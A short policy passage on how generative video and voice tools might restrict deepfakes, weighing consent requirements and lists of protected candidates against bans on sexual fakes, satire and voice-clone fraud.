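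Act-based rules are also harder to write for fraud and political deception than for sexual fakes. A video of a politician at a lectern may be a joke, an authorised advertisement or a lie, and the tool gets much the same request each time. Requiring consent from everyone depicted, as Sora did, covers private people too, but it rules out most satire. A list of protected candidates during an election can therefore be worth having alongside a general ban on sexual fakes. With that ban in place, adding a singer or a senator to the list doesn't give anyone a reason to use the tool to make sexual fakes of someone else. The list could still lead a scammer to clone a grandson's voice instead of a senator's, unless the company also requires proof that the speaker agreed.
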